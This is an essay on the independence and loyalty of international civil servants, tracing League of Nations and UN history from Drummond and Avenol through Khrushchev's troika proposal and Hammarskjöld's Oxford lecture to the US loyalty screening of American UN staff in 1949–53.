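# Loyalty of International Civil Servants Who Are Nationals of Rival States

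## What an international civil servant owes, and to whom

International civil servants work for bodies such as the United Nations and answer only to them. They write reports, run programmes and prepare the meetings where governments make decisions. Each is also a national of a state that may be a rival of their colleagues' states.

Suppose a UN official is drafting a report on a dispute in which her own country has a stake. A diplomat from her country's mission, a former colleague, asks to read the draft before it goes to her director. He asks for no changes. If she hands it over, her government learns the findings before any other government and gains time to prepare a reply or lobby against them. If she refuses, she disappoints the ministry that once employed her and may one day decide whether to rehire her.

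### The duties in the Charter

Article 100 of the UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, governs both of them. Under paragraph 1, the Secretary-General and the staff, who together make up the Secretariat, "shall not seek or receive instructions from any Government" or from any other outside authority. Under paragraph 2, member states undertake to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to seek to influence them, so the diplomat in the example has a duty too.

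Although a request to read a draft is not quite an instruction, the article still limits how the official may respond. Paragraph 1 also bars any action that might reflect on her position as an official responsible only to the organization. Under the UN's *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*, staff should also avoid helping third parties, including member states' representatives, where the help might amount to preferential treatment.

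Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff according to regulations set by the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Paragraph 3 makes "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the paramount criterion for hiring. Second to that, the Secretary-General must pay due regard to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. The article gives no state the right to nominate anyone.

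Each official personally accepts these duties by signing an oath on appointment. Samir Sanbar, a former Assistant Secretary-General, recited his from memory in Global Issues' *UN Staff Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (2026). He had promised to act "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", with only the UN's interests in view, and not to seek or accept instructions. "Accept" is more practical than the Charter's "receive", since officials cannot prevent instructions from being sent to them. Experts on mission, who work for the UN without joining its staff, make nearly the same declaration under regulations that the UN (2002) issued for them.

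None of this requires officials to give up their nationality or their opinions. In 2025 the International Civil Service Commission, the expert body that oversees conditions of service across the UN system, adopted a revised text of the Standards, last revised in 2012, and sent it to the General Assembly for approval (International Training Centre of the ILO, *Human Resources questions*, 2025). In the new text officials need not give up "their personal political views or national perspectives", though they must keep a broad international outlook and may not take sides in public on controversial matters. They may also give governments factual information and technical advice, but it would be improper to write a delegate's speech without the approval of the head of the organization. In guidance published by FICSA, a federation of staff associations, the test for political activity is whether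 it reflects badly on the independence and impartiality of the service. So the official in the example may think her government is right and may have lunch with the diplomat, but she may not work for him.

### From national delegations to one staff

Most international offices of the nineteenth century had no such rule. Swiss authorities supervised the telegraph and postal bureaux, for example. According to *The international civil service*, a legal history by Tavadian (2024), nobody at the 1868 telegraph conference raised the question of independence. Rivalry led states to raise it in 1875, four years after the Franco-Prussian War, when Germany agreed to join a permanent bureau of weights and measures in Paris only if it was neutral and independent. The founding states put the bureau under an international committee and let its director hire most of the staff.

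The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, faced the same choice on a larger scale. One plan at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 called for a secretariat of national delegations, each paid by and responsible to its own government, with a Secretary-General to coordinate them. The rival plan called for a single staff of men and women of many nationalities, responsible only to the Secretary-General. Eric Drummond, the British official whom the Treaty of Versailles named as the first Secretary-General, pressed for the single staff. He argued that earlier conferences had suffered from a lack of impartial preparation, and that governments needed someone to set out a problem and mark the points of agreement before their delegates met.

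In May 1920 a committee under Arthur Balfour, a former British prime minister who had been Drummond's superior in government service, sided with Drummond, and the League's Council adopted its report. The League's Staff Regulations of 1922 then made officials responsible to the Secretary-General alone and barred them from seeking or receiving instructions from any other authority, in wording close to that of the later Charter. Tavadian has no doubt that a secretariat of national delegations would have been less effective. This is a guess, since no such League existed, though the older offices give it some support. The struggle over who would fill the posts continued, and by 1930 member states were arguing about how to share out the League's top jobs.

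Drummond asked more of his staff than the UN now does. "They must divest themselves of national preconceptions," he told the *Manchester Guardian* in 1919. The UN became stricter about honours, however. Balfour proposed that officials accept none while in service, except for what they had done before their appointment. When a UN official was nominated to the French Légion d'honneur in 1987 for such earlier service, the UN's Legal Counsel ruled that he would have to wait until he left the organization.

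### Appointments, national shares and discipline

A career appointment, which the UN calls "continuing" or "permanent", has no end date. A fixed-term appointment ends on a stated date unless the organization renews it. In a secondment, a government lends one of its employees to the organization for a fixed time. The UN's *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), a review by the General Assembly's budget advisers, counts 36,757 Secretariat staff at the end of 2023. Of these, 24,437 held fixed-term appointments and 9,116 held continuing or permanent ones.

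Whether the difference matters for loyalty is an old dispute. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, then Secretary-General, told the Assembly's budget committee in 1986 that independence did not necessarily depend on permanence, as long as an official answered only to the Secretary-General and knew that the organization would protect her from interference, prosecution and worse. Tavadian counts a career service among the essential characteristics of an independent staff and lists secondment among the state practices that weaken it. Pérez de Cuéllar was right about what officials owe, since under the Standards a seconded official has the same duties as any other. But a seconded official knows that in two years' time she will be working for her own government, a concern that an official with a career contract does not have. Court rulings on secondments that governments end early have made her position harder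 still.

Since 1988 the UN has guided the geographical distribution of its staff by calculating a "desirable range" of posts for each member state. The range depends mostly on membership and the state's share of the budget, with a small weight for population. In 2024 the UN extended the system to all regular-budget posts at Professional level and above, except language posts. The table shows how some states stood against their ranges that autumn.

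| State | Staff in counted posts | Desirable range |
|---|---|---|
| China | 152 | 413–558 |
| Japan | 84 | 204–276 |
| United States | 435 | 543–734 |
| Italy | 161 | 87–117 |
| Kenya | 88 | 5–22 |

China had the largest shortfall of any state, with little more than a third of its minimum. The General Assembly has encouraged the Secretary-General to bring every underrepresented state within its range by 2030, so the pressure to hire more Chinese nationals is official policy. But the ranges cover a small part of the organization. In his October 2025 report, the Secretary-General gave the number of counted posts as 5,127, in a Secretariat of 35,231 staff. A state below its range has a claim to more posts for its nationals but no legal say in which nationals get them.

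Only the organization can discipline an official for breaking the rule. One past case resembles the opening example in reverse. An official gave colleagues an unofficial early version of a government's proposal without saying where it came from or asking his superiors. The Secretary-General censured him in writing for letting himself become a channel between a delegation and the Secretariat. In Judgement No. 377, the UN Administrative Tribunal, which then heard staff disputes, upheld the censure, noted that it was the mildest penalty available, and called it a warning to others. Today an official who contests a dismissal goes first to the UN Dispute Tribunal and then to the Appeals Tribunal, and the organization can lose at both. UN Today describes a man who won there after the UN ended his employment over his private life.

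Governments that break their half of Article 100 face much lighter consequences than staff who break theirs. When Pérez de Cuéllar complained in the 1980s of arrests, travel limits and taxes "designed to invade the salaries of officials", the General Assembly called on states to respect the staff's immunities "scrupulously". In 1987 the heads of the UN agencies went further. They agreed that if a country unlawfully held an official and the employing organization could not carry out its duties towards that person, the Secretary-General should ask the agencies to suspend all but humanitarian work there. The agreement did not cover quieter breaches, such as a diplomat asking an official for a draft.

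### Selection, dependence and instruction

A home government can gain control of an official by choosing who goes, by holding power over the person's pay, family or future, or by giving orders. The International Institute of Agriculture, which states founded in 1905, is an example of control through selection. Its staff were not allowed to take instructions from governments, but 42 of its 53 employees were Italian and its governing members were diplomats accredited to Italy. Tavadian, drawing on a 1931 study, concludes that the Italian government in effect ran the institute.

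An official can depend on their home state even when it gives them no orders. In 1987 a member state conscripted one of its nationals who held a fixed-term appointment with the UN's commission for Western Asia, which was then based in that country. The UN's Legal Counsel found no legal ground to object and doubted whether the official would have a right to the job afterwards. The prospect of promotion at home can also create dependence. In 1921 a League of Nations committee warned, in what became known as the Noblemaire report, that staff who came from national administrations would keep thinking of promotion at home and might lean towards their own government's view.

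The simplest way for a government to influence its nationals on an international staff is to give them orders. Staff of the early commissions that managed shipping on the Rhine and the Danube openly took orders from the governments that sent them, although by 1878 the Danube commission's member states recognised its staff as international. Since the League of Nations, officials who take such orders have had to do so secretly.

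Article 100 works best against government instructions to officials, where there is an act to prove. It is much harder to apply to selection, because an official whose government backed her for her opinions breaks no rule by holding them. In 1986 the Group of 18, a group of government experts, found that political pressure on the choice of staff had damaged the UN's personnel management. The General Assembly had already declared in 1980 that no post should be the "exclusive preserve" of any state, meaning a post repeatedly filled by that state's nationals. Blue Smoke's *ringfencing and the general assembly* (2023), from a newsletter on senior UN appointments, traces the Assembly's modern objections to this practice back to that resolution, which the Assembly followed in 1986 with a call for rotation in top posts. There was no consensus on the Group of 18's specific proposals for putting the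 principle into effect.

### Biased work and leaked information

The official in the opening example could mishandle the draft report in two ways. She might soften a finding to suit her government, which would make the report less accurate. Or she might leave the text unchanged but send a copy to the mission, which would give other states reason to object even though the report was still accurate.

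Slanted drafting and leaks require different safeguards. Colleagues of other nationalities can catch a slanted paragraph by comparing it with the evidence and arguing about it, and a director can send it back. Reviewing a sound report won't reveal whether someone leaked the material behind it, so protection against leaks comes from limiting who sees the material and recording who opened it.

Recruiting a team from several rival states makes a one-sided report less likely, but it can also make leaks worse, because each of those states then has a national on the team whom it can ask for the draft.

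## Proposals to share the top posts among rival powers, 1930 and 1960–61

Nationals of rival powers held the top posts in the League of Nations. By unwritten agreement, the Secretary-General was an Englishman and his deputy a Frenchman. After Germany joined in 1926, the three Under-Secretaries-General below them were a German, an Italian and a Japanese. In *The German Attempt to Reform the League*, Lee (1977) found from the German foreign ministry's files that these three worked mainly as liaisons with their home governments, while the directors below them ran the departments.

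In 1930 Italy and Germany tried to strengthen this arrangement and make it official. In 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed that three people run the UN instead of a single Secretary-General. Both proposals came from powers that distrusted the Secretary-General and wanted their own people to share his authority.

### Italian and German officials in Geneva

By 1926 Mussolini's regime was putting pressure on Italians who worked for the League, a process that Tollardo (2014), in *Italy and the League of Nations*, calls "Fascistization". In June of that year a brawl broke out in Geneva's Plainpalais district, where Italian Fascists, many of them League officials, were at odds with Italian anti-Fascists. Giuseppe Rocca, an Italian member of the staff, gave up his post and fled to America after Fascists threatened him. Eric Drummond, the Secretary-General, tolerated the disruption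 because he did not want to upset Italy, the League's third most powerful member. The Italian Under-Secretary-General of the day also had great influence over the other Italians' work and lives in Geneva. Tollardo does not treat them all as Fascists. Many had mixed loyalties, and some contributed to the League's work in unexpected ways.

Selection probably mattered as much as threats. In the late 1920s Italy and Germany pressed Drummond to hire government officials, especially diplomats they considered reliable. Tavadian, quoting a history of the League, repeats the two governments' argument that they had fewer nationals in the Secretariat than Britain or France. But in February 1930 Ernst von Weizsäcker, who ran the German foreign ministry's League section, counted eleven officials each for Britain and Italy and nine each for Germany and France. Lee checked the League's confidential staff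 lists and found that France had never had more officials than Germany since 1927. Germany had a better case on rank, since all but one of its nationals were ordinary members of a section.

Most of the Germans in the Secretariat came from the foreign ministry or another ministry in Berlin, and some kept working for their ministry. In May 1929 Albert Dufour-Feronce, the German Under-Secretary-General, and Max Beer, a German in the League's information department, wrote Germany's reply to several plans for reforming the Secretariat, including one by their own chief, Drummond. They did this although the Staff Regulations required them to act only in the League's interests.

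### The Committee of Thirteen

Later in 1929 the League's Assembly set up a thirteen-member committee to examine the Secretariat, after complaints that its international spirit was fading. The committee's majority wanted long-term contracts, pensions and five more Under-Secretaries-General, preferably from states without a permanent seat on the League's Council. The German and Italian members, Johann von Bernstorff and Gallavresi, wrote a minority report that supported long contracts only for translators and technicians. They also wanted to abolish the post of Deputy Secretary-General, divide the Secretariat's sections among five Under-Secretaries-General, and require the Secretary-General to consult these five as a committee.

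League officials were behind this plan too. Dufour and his Italian counterpart, Giacomo Paulucci di Calboli, worked out the minority's position in April and May 1930, and it would have given both their posts more power.

According to The Spectator's *The League Secretariat*, the minority wanted to replace the international civil service with national delegates on loan to Geneva. The summary was hostile, but short contracts would have pushed the Secretariat in that direction, because staff who expect to return to a ministry have a reason to please it. Italy's grievance, reported in the Taranaki Daily News' *League of Nations* (1930), was that Britain and France held 40 per cent of the higher posts and that Drummond and his deputy, Joseph Avenol, dominated the rest. The minority plan would have replaced two dominant powers with five. Germany had hoped that smaller states would support the plan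 to break the Anglo-French hold, but they voted with the majority, which was offering them posts.

In the autumn of 1930, the Assembly's budget committee considered the minority's proposal for a consultative committee. Drummond spoke briefly against it, and the delegates voted it down. Germany accepted long-term contracts and pensions in return for another review of the top posts. Early in 1931, the Committee of Thirteen decided to leave those posts unchanged for the time being.

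From 1932 each official had to sign a declaration promising not to seek or receive instructions from any government, and a separate provision covered the Secretary-General. Tavadian takes these tighter rules as a strong sign that Drummond doubted his successor's allegiance. That may be right about the provision for the Secretary-General, but the Assembly's budget committee had already asked for a staff declaration in 1930, before anyone knew who the successor would be.

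### How Avenol got the job, and what he did with it

Drummond did not want Avenol to succeed him. He recommended a Dutch judge, Willem van Eysinga, perhaps without knowing that British and French negotiators had agreed in 1919 that a Frenchman would come next. Germany also wanted someone from a neutral country, and its first list consisted of three Scandinavians and a Dutchman. Bernhard von Bülow, the senior official at the German foreign ministry, described Avenol as a calm and objective man who tried to treat Germany justly, but ruled him out in the same sentence, evidently because he was French.

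Germany agreed to accept Avenol as Secretary-General in October 1932, after one of its delegates, Werner von Rheinbaben, talked with a French senator for forty-five minutes. In return, the German Under-Secretary-General got the Economic and Financial Sections. Germany also got a rule that no state could have more than two high officials at once, which forced out Pierre Comert, the French head of the information department. Formally, all these officials still served only the League.

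The bargain did not keep Germany in the League for long. Lee follows the German officials only to December 1932, ten months before Germany announced its withdrawal. By then Paul Barandon, a lawyer and the only German whom Drummond considered first-class, was near the end of his contract. More is known about the Italians. Pietro Stoppani, Massimo Pilotti and Alberto Berio were all in Geneva when Italy left in 1937. Tollardo calls Stoppani the internationalist, Pilotti the opportunist and Berio the diplomat. Although the same home government had put pressure on all three, they ended up with quite different attitudes to the League. Italy drew on the experience of such men again when it returned to international organizations after 1945.

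Avenol took over as the League's Secretary-General in 1933, and under him staff of some nationalities openly sided with their governments. In June 1940, after the Germans had occupied Paris, he proposed to senior colleagues that they work with Hitler to unite Europe and drive England out of it. He dismissed all the League's British officials and privately pledged his allegiance to Marshal Pétain, the new French leader. Tavadian takes much of this from James Barros's book on Avenol, *Betrayal from Within*, so the account is weighted against him. Even so, dismissing staff by nationality breaks the most basic rule of an international secretariat, whatever his motives.

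Avenol's case is a good argument against relying on one person at the top, but an equally good one against bargaining over who that person should be, since he owed the job to his nationality.

### The Congo and the three-person plan

The UN's founders gave its Secretary-General more political power than Drummond had, and Dag Hammarskjöld, a Swede, had to use it in the Congo. In July 1960 the Security Council authorized him, in a single paragraph, to give the newly independent state military assistance until its own forces could cope. The mineral-rich province of Katanga had already seceded, and in September President Joseph Kasavubu and Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba each declared the other dismissed.

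Andrew Cordier, an American who was temporarily in charge of the UN operation, closed the airports to all but UN traffic and shut the radio station in the capital. He could defend both steps as ways to prevent a civil war, but they hurt Lumumba far more than Kasavubu. Lumumba had been moving troops in Soviet aircraft, while Kasavubu could still broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river.

On 23 September 1960 Khrushchev asked the General Assembly to replace the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western powers, the Soviet bloc and the non-aligned states. Diplomats called the proposal the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses. In October he called on Hammarskjöld to resign, and Hammarskjöld refused.

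The best-known argument for the plan comes from a newspaper column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who reported in April 1961 that Khrushchev had told him there were neutral countries but "no neutral men". Lippmann concluded that Moscow no longer believed in an impartial international civil servant. Hammarskjöld said he did not know whether this was an accurate summary of the Soviet view.

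Khrushchev's proposal could be defended without accusing anyone of bad faith. A Security Council resolution settles only what its members can agree on, so somebody has to decide later where the troops go and which government they deal with. A state's civil servants can keep out of politics because ministers make such choices. The UN has no ministers, so when the Council is deadlocked the Secretary-General has to choose. Even an honest Secretary-General's convictions affect what seems reasonable to him, and he can't set them aside to check. On this argument, a great power has little reason to trust its vital interests to the judgement of someone it cannot remove. It would be safer to give each camp one of its own people and let them settle matters openly. The UN's founders had partly accepted this reasoning when they let each permanent member of the Council veto the choice of Secretary-General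 on the ground that the job was political.

### Hammarskjöld's answer at Oxford

Hammarskjöld replied in a lecture on 30 May 1961, while the Soviet Union was still attacking him over the Congo. Oscar Schachter, the legal adviser who helped him prepare it, later described it as both a personal and a legal defence. In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961) accepts at the outset that if no one can be neutral, the experiment with international secretariats rests on a mistake, and states would have to start their thinking again from where they stood in 1919.

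Hammarskjöld then distinguishes two meanings of "neutrality". In Drummond's day it meant keeping out of politics. The League's staff were to prepare decisions without suggesting what they should be, and Drummond never addressed the Assembly. Hammarskjöld argues that the Charter ended this. Article 98 allows the General Assembly and the Security Council to give the Secretary-General other functions, including political ones, and Article 99 lets him bring threats to peace before the Security Council on his own initiative. In his view, a Secretary-General who refused to take a stand on a political matter after the Security Council had asked him to act would be breaking the Charter. The Secretary-General must still be neutral in the sense of not letting national or group interests or ideologies influence his actions.

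At San Francisco in 1945, some states proposed electing deputies in the same way as the Secretary-General. The conference refused because such deputies would answer to whoever had elected them, and it also rejected any division of responsibility among a "cabinet". Later that year, in London, most states turned down a proposal to require governments' approval for the hiring of their own nationals. Its sponsor had argued that a secretariat needs the confidence of governments, and that officials would serve the UN alone once hired. Hammarskjöld adds that geographical distribution never meant political or ideological representation. His history is a good account of what the Charter meant in 1945, but it does not refute Khrushchev, who wanted to change the Charter.

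Hammarskjöld also discusses how staff contracts could produce the same result less openly. Some governments wanted most officials to be on short loans from national service, which would turn the Secretariat into an "intergovernmental" body. He welcomed some seconded officials and thought they did valuable work, provided that he could keep them off assignments where their nationality would embarrass them. He thought they should make up no more than about a third of the staff.

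The longest part of the lecture is about discretion. Hammarskjöld admits that mandates are often vague and that the Council can rarely clarify them, because its members agree on general wording but disagree about particular cases. He rejects the idea that the Secretary-General should do nothing until they agree, because a resolution remains in force until the body that passed it decides otherwise, and almost any decision about the make-up or role of the Congo force would have offended someone.

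Hammarskjöld says he decides by looking first at the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, then at generally accepted law and precedents in earlier UN resolutions. If these do not settle the matter, he talks privately with the member states' permanent missions in New York. For the UN forces in Egypt and the Congo, he also had advisory committees of governments with differing interests. He reports to the Security Council and the General Assembly as fully as he can, and asks for their guidance whenever he might get it.

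Hammarskjöld relies on the official's conscience for the choices that still remain. The official may have sympathies and ideals of his own, but like a judge, he must know what they are and "meticulously check himself" so that they do not affect his actions. Two weeks later Hammarskjöld told reporters that there was no neutral man, but there could be "neutral action by the right kind of man".

Western critics had also argued for an intergovernmental secretariat, because they thought an international one was moving too far ahead of its members and adding to tension. Hammarskjöld ended the lecture by warning that giving way to this view might prove to be "the Munich of international co-operation" and might lead to war. This is the weakest passage in the lecture. He gives no reason to expect war from a change in how the UN fills its offices, and his comparison with the appeasement of Hitler exaggerates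 the stakes of an administrative question.

### What a veto inside the Secretariat would have done

Khrushchev's plan to replace the Secretary-General with three officials, one each from the Western, Soviet and non-aligned groups, would protect Soviet interests only if each official had a veto. Under majority rule, the Western and non-aligned officials could outvote the Soviet one. But a veto would let any of the three stop the UN from acting on a resolution that the Security Council had already passed.

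Under that rule Cordier could not have closed the airports without the consent of a Soviet colleague, who would surely have refused. Leaving them open would also have favored one side, Lumumba's. A veto in the Secretariat would have let whichever side gained from delay block a decision. It would also have applied beyond peacekeeping, to the wording of reports, the choice of staff and which facts to put before the Council. In March 1961 the Soviet Union proposed that three administrators, instead of one, run inspections under a nuclear test ban, which would have let each side block inspections of itself.

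But Hammarskjöld's answer that the political organs can always tell him to stop overlooks a real Soviet complaint. In the Security Council, any permanent member can veto such an instruction. So once the Council had given him a mandate, the United States could keep it in force, however much the Soviet Union disliked how he used it. The Soviet bloc did not have the votes to stop him in the Assembly either. Khrushchev wanted to be able to withdraw consent he had already given. A time limit on each mandate would have met this concern without allowing a veto over daily work, because the Council would have had to vote again to keep an operation going.

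The League's minority plan was less drastic. The Secretary-General would have had to consult a committee but could still have overruled it, so work would have gone on. Leaks were the greater danger. Dufour already sat in the weekly meetings where the League's senior officials settled policy while he was helping Berlin with its plans. A duty to consult would have guaranteed officials like him a say in the most sensitive business as well.

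### Whether outsiders can check for neutrality

Outsiders can check much of Hammarskjöld's method. They can read the resolution, the Charter and the precedents, judge whether a decision follows from them, and see whether he reported back to the Council. They cannot check his conversations with missions in the same way, because he valued those for their privacy.

Hammarskjöld says that an official who knows himself to be free of personal influences has done his duty and can face the criticism. Outsiders cannot check this last step. A biased official may be just as sure of himself, and governments that already distrust him may be just as sure of their own judgment. Hammarskjöld also argues that if respect for law and truth brings an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict is a sign of his neutrality. But partisans get into conflicts too, so this is true only if we already know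 that the official is acting from respect for law and truth.

The comparison with judges suggests a better test than conscience. Judges also have opinions, and we do not rely on their word that they have set them aside. They publish their reasons, the losing side can often appeal, and they are expected to withdraw from cases in which they have an interest. No court hears appeals against the Secretary-General's political decisions, but he can publish his reasons, and over time outsiders can see whether he ever decides against his own country or bloc. Nationals of an interested state can also be kept out of the decision, as Hammarskjöld wanted to do with secondees. That would have been a good rule for the Congo, where an American made a choice that damaged Moscow's ally.

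I think the weakness of Khrushchev's argument is that even if no one is neutral, some people may be less partisan than others. Nor will three partisans necessarily be fairer than one person who has to explain himself. Governments act as if neutrality comes in degrees, which is why Germany wanted a Scandinavian or a Dutchman to run the League. Hammarskjöld was right that people with opinions can act fairly, but he had much less to offer a government that wanted to know whether they had done so.

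### What the UN adopted after his death

Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash on 18 September 1961, on his way to talks about Katanga. The Soviet Union gave up its demand that three people share the post, and the bargaining turned to the next Secretary-General's advisers. On 3 November the General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation, appointed U Thant of Burma as Acting Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term.

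Thant told the Assembly that he would choose a small number of Under-Secretaries as his principal advisers and consult them on important questions. They would include Ralph Bunche, an American, and Georgy Arkadev, a Soviet national. This was similar to what the League's minority had proposed in 1930, but the minority wanted to oblige the Secretary-General to consult, while Thant did so by choice and picked the advisers himself. Khrushchev got a Soviet adviser near the top, but no veto. In November 1962 the Assembly gave Thant a full term, still as the UN's only head.

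## The United States investigates its own nationals at the UN, 1949–1986

The US government suspected that some Americans on the UN staff were Communists, and between 1949 and 1953 it built a system for investigating every American employee. Americans held 1,601 of the 3,356 jobs at UN headquarters in 1953.

### A secret arrangement with Trygve Lie

When governments were writing the Charter, the United States argued that the UN must have a free hand in choosing its staff. For some years afterwards it neither recommended Americans for UN jobs nor cleared them. But in the autumn of 1949 the State Department secretly arranged with Trygve Lie, the Norwegian who was the UN's first Secretary-General, to tell him when it objected to an American employee or applicant. Matthews (1953) described the arrangement in *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*,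 a secret circular to 62 American posts abroad.

American secrecy rules kept these objections very short, so Lie learned that Washington disapproved of someone but little about why. He also believed he had no authority to dismiss people for being Communists. When he did let such a person go, he had to rely on some other power in the staff regulations, and the employee could not answer the real objection. The Department's historians later found no document setting up the arrangement, and during 1953 its officials were trying to work out how it had begun.

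By October 1952, Congress knew something of the State Department's reports to the UN on American Communists. In *The Secretary of State to Senator Alexander Wiley* (1952), Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the senator that his officials passed on what they knew about American Communists whom the UN employed or might employ, and that the Secretary-General decided what to do with the information. Acheson added that Communists on the staff had no access to American secrets there because the United States sent the UN no classified information.

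### The hearings and the three jurists

In the summer of 1952, a federal grand jury in New York began investigating Americans at the UN. Senate investigators also questioned some of them. Some witnesses refused to say whether they had belonged to the Communist Party or taken part in espionage, citing their right under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution not to incriminate themselves. Secretary-General Trygve Lie suspended those who refused or put them on leave, then dismissed them.

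A refusal to answer was weak evidence of spying, because anyone who had once joined the Communist Party also had reason to keep quiet at a time when American courts were sending its leaders to prison.

Lie asked three jurists for advice: William Mitchell, a former US Attorney General, Paul Veldekens, a Belgian professor, and Sir Edwin Herbert, who had directed censorship in wartime Britain. They told him to treat it as "of the first importance" not to employ any American whom he had reasonable grounds to believe "has been, is, or is likely to be" engaged in espionage or subversion against the United States. They said the American government should give him the information he needed, but the decision should be his alone. They also thought he could dismiss staff on grounds beyond those in the staff regulations.

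On 11 December 1952 Byron Price, the American in charge of UN administration, told the staff that decisions would follow the jurists' principles. *U.N. Judgment Day*, an American polemic that welcomed the jurists' report, quotes his announcement. The words "is likely to be" should have worried the staff most, because people cannot disprove a prediction about what they will do.

### How Executive Order 10422 worked

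President Truman signed the order on 9 January 1953, eleven days before he left office. Its procedures came from Executive Order 9835, his 1947 programme for checking the loyalty of federal employees. The diplomat John S. Service lost his job under that programme in 1951, although the State Department had at first cleared him (Handler 2026, *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*). President Eisenhower abolished the programme's loyalty boards in April 1953, so in June he created the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board for the UN scheme.

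The United Nations (1953) printed the amended text in a report that November. The procedure ran as follows:

1. The Secretary-General sent the State Department the name of every American whom the UN employed or was considering.
2. The US Civil Service Commission searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence and congressional committees. For anyone staying longer than ninety days, it also went to local police, schools and former employers.
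3. The FBI carried out a full field investigation of internationally recruited staff on longer contracts, and of anyone else about whom the search had turned up "derogatory information".
4. If the FBI's report contained such information, the Board, made up of at least three Commission officials, took the case. The person could see the allegations, bring a lawyer and witnesses, and cross-examine, as far as security allowed.
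5. The Board decided whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" to the US government. It could consider espionage and treason, but also "sympathetic association" with any group on the Attorney General's list of subversive organizations.
6. The Secretary of State passed the Board's finding to the Secretary-General as an advisory opinion, and he made the decision.

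The last step kept the scheme formally within the Charter. But the Board could also send the Secretary-General derogatory information at any stage, before the person had had a hearing. The Board was assessing loyalty to the United States, which the Charter does not require of UN staff. An official's loyalty to her own government matters to the UN only if disloyalty leads her to do something that makes her unfit for the job.

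Matthews knew that the Board would look for doubts about loyalty, while Lie would look for likely subversion. He thought this difference would help persuade other governments that Washington was not trying to destroy Lie's independence. He also hoped that the American information would lead Lie to the same conclusion as the Board.

By November 1953 the Board had not sent the UN any opinions, though the UN had received information on other matters, such as convictions for ordinary crimes. Meanwhile, a few other governments had started sending the UN derogatory information about their own nationals on its staff.

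### The case for screening, and the debate of 1953

The UN had its headquarters in New York, Americans made up nearly half the staff there, and American soldiers were fighting Communist armies in Korea under the UN flag. Any host government would want to know whether some of those officials worked for the other side. Acheson could not see how someone who owed allegiance to the Cominform, the Soviet-led association of Communist parties, could be a devoted employee of the UN. Article 100 supports him, since a party run from Moscow is also an outside authority. An American who took its orders would have been breaking her oath to the UN, regardless of her obligations to the United States. The UN had no police files it could search for such people.

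One delegate defended Lie on narrower grounds at the General Assembly's 421st meeting. According to the United Nations record, the delegate argued that Lie had never asked Washington whom to appoint, but had asked for names and information, which he could use as he saw fit.

Poland, a member of the Soviet bloc, led the attack on 31 March 1953. In the UN General Assembly's *420th Plenary Meeting* (1953), its delegate, Birecki, claimed that Lie had dismissed about 200 people in the previous year, though he did not say how many of them were suspected Communists. He complained that Lie had let the FBI work inside headquarters and given it access to staff files. Laugier (1953), a Frenchman who had served under Lie as an Assistant Secretary-General, also wrote in the Paris newspaper *Combat* that American investigators had worked on UN premises. Birecki read out some of the evidence against one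 official who had been forced to resign. A witness had heard from a spy in 1937 about a man the witness believed to be this official.

Birecki's best argument was that protecting the UN's host country did not explain why the United States was investigating Americans at agencies in Paris, Geneva and Rome. The order allowed these investigations by arrangement with the head of each organization. The United States was therefore claiming a right over its citizens wherever they worked, and every other member state could claim the same right over its own. Acheson's letter also weakens the security argument, because the Secretariat held no American secrets for a disloyal official to steal.

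The Polish government did not support independent officials itself, but some of America's allies were also uneasy. Norway's delegate spoke of fears for the Secretariat's integrity, and Belgium's said the staff were demoralized. Before the debate, Matthews had listed eight countries with considerable reservations about the jurists' advice: India, Canada, the Netherlands, Egypt, Belgium, Sweden, Mexico and France. Several delegates had told the Americans privately that no independent staff could survive that advice. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines praised the staff Lie had recruited, but said the dismissals had disturbed every member government. He thought it too early for the Assembly to settle a long-term policy.

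Matthews expected a majority to accept the jurists' advice only if convinced that the UN would otherwise lose American support. He warned that Congress might withhold money or make it illegal for Americans to take UN jobs without clearance, and a senator had already introduced a bill with criminal penalties. On 1 April the Assembly avoided the question. It expressed confidence that the Secretary-General would respect Articles 100 and 101, and asked for a report.

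### The tribunal rules on the dismissals

Twenty-one of the dismissed Americans had appealed to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which issued its judgments on 21 August 1953. Dag Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie that April, had to deal with the results.

| Type of case | Applicants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary appointment | 10 | 9 lost, 1 won |
| Permanent appointment | 10 | 10 won |
| Summary dismissal for serious misconduct | 1 | Sent back to an internal appeals board |

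The Tribunal held that it could not judge whether agreements between the Secretary-General and member states, like the one of 1949, were valid under the Charter. It could only decide whether he had followed the staff regulations. The Assembly had given him wide discretion over temporary staff in 1952, so he could dismiss them if he thought this served the UN's interests and he had no improper motive. He lost only one case involving a temporary employee, Judgement No. 18, in which the judges ruled that belonging to a particular party was not in itself a reason for dismissal.

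The permanent staff were in a much stronger position because the regulations listed every ground on which Lie could end their contracts. The judges rejected the jurists' view that he could go beyond the list. Lie had relied on "unsatisfactory services", but this meant poor work, and staying silent before a Senate subcommittee was not part of the staff's work. It was not obviously serious misconduct either. The judges noted that Lie had found the law on the Fifth Amendment so unclear that he had asked for advice. He had also paid the dismissed staff indemnities, which the regulations prohibited in cases of serious misconduct.

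The Tribunal ordered Hammarskjöld to take back four of the eleven winners. He refused, as the Tribunal's statute allowed, and in October it awarded the four money instead. The eleven awards ranged from $4,730 to $40,000 and totaled $170,730, plus back pay, legal costs of $300 each and, in one case, pension rights.

These cases are strong evidence that international civil servants' independence depends on a permanent contract when a powerful government wants them dismissed. Lie had put staff with and without permanent contracts under the same pressure, and only those with permanent contracts could resist it in court.

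Hammarskjöld responded by asking the Assembly for more power over the staff. He wanted wider grounds for ending permanent contracts and a ban on political activity other than voting, unless he had authorized it. He insisted that he had not designed the changes for any particular country or moment. The Assembly widened the grounds for dismissal that December. He seems to have seen no conflict between these powers and the staff independence he later defended at Oxford, since he thought that independence depended on a Secretary-General who could enforce it himself.

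### Who had to pay

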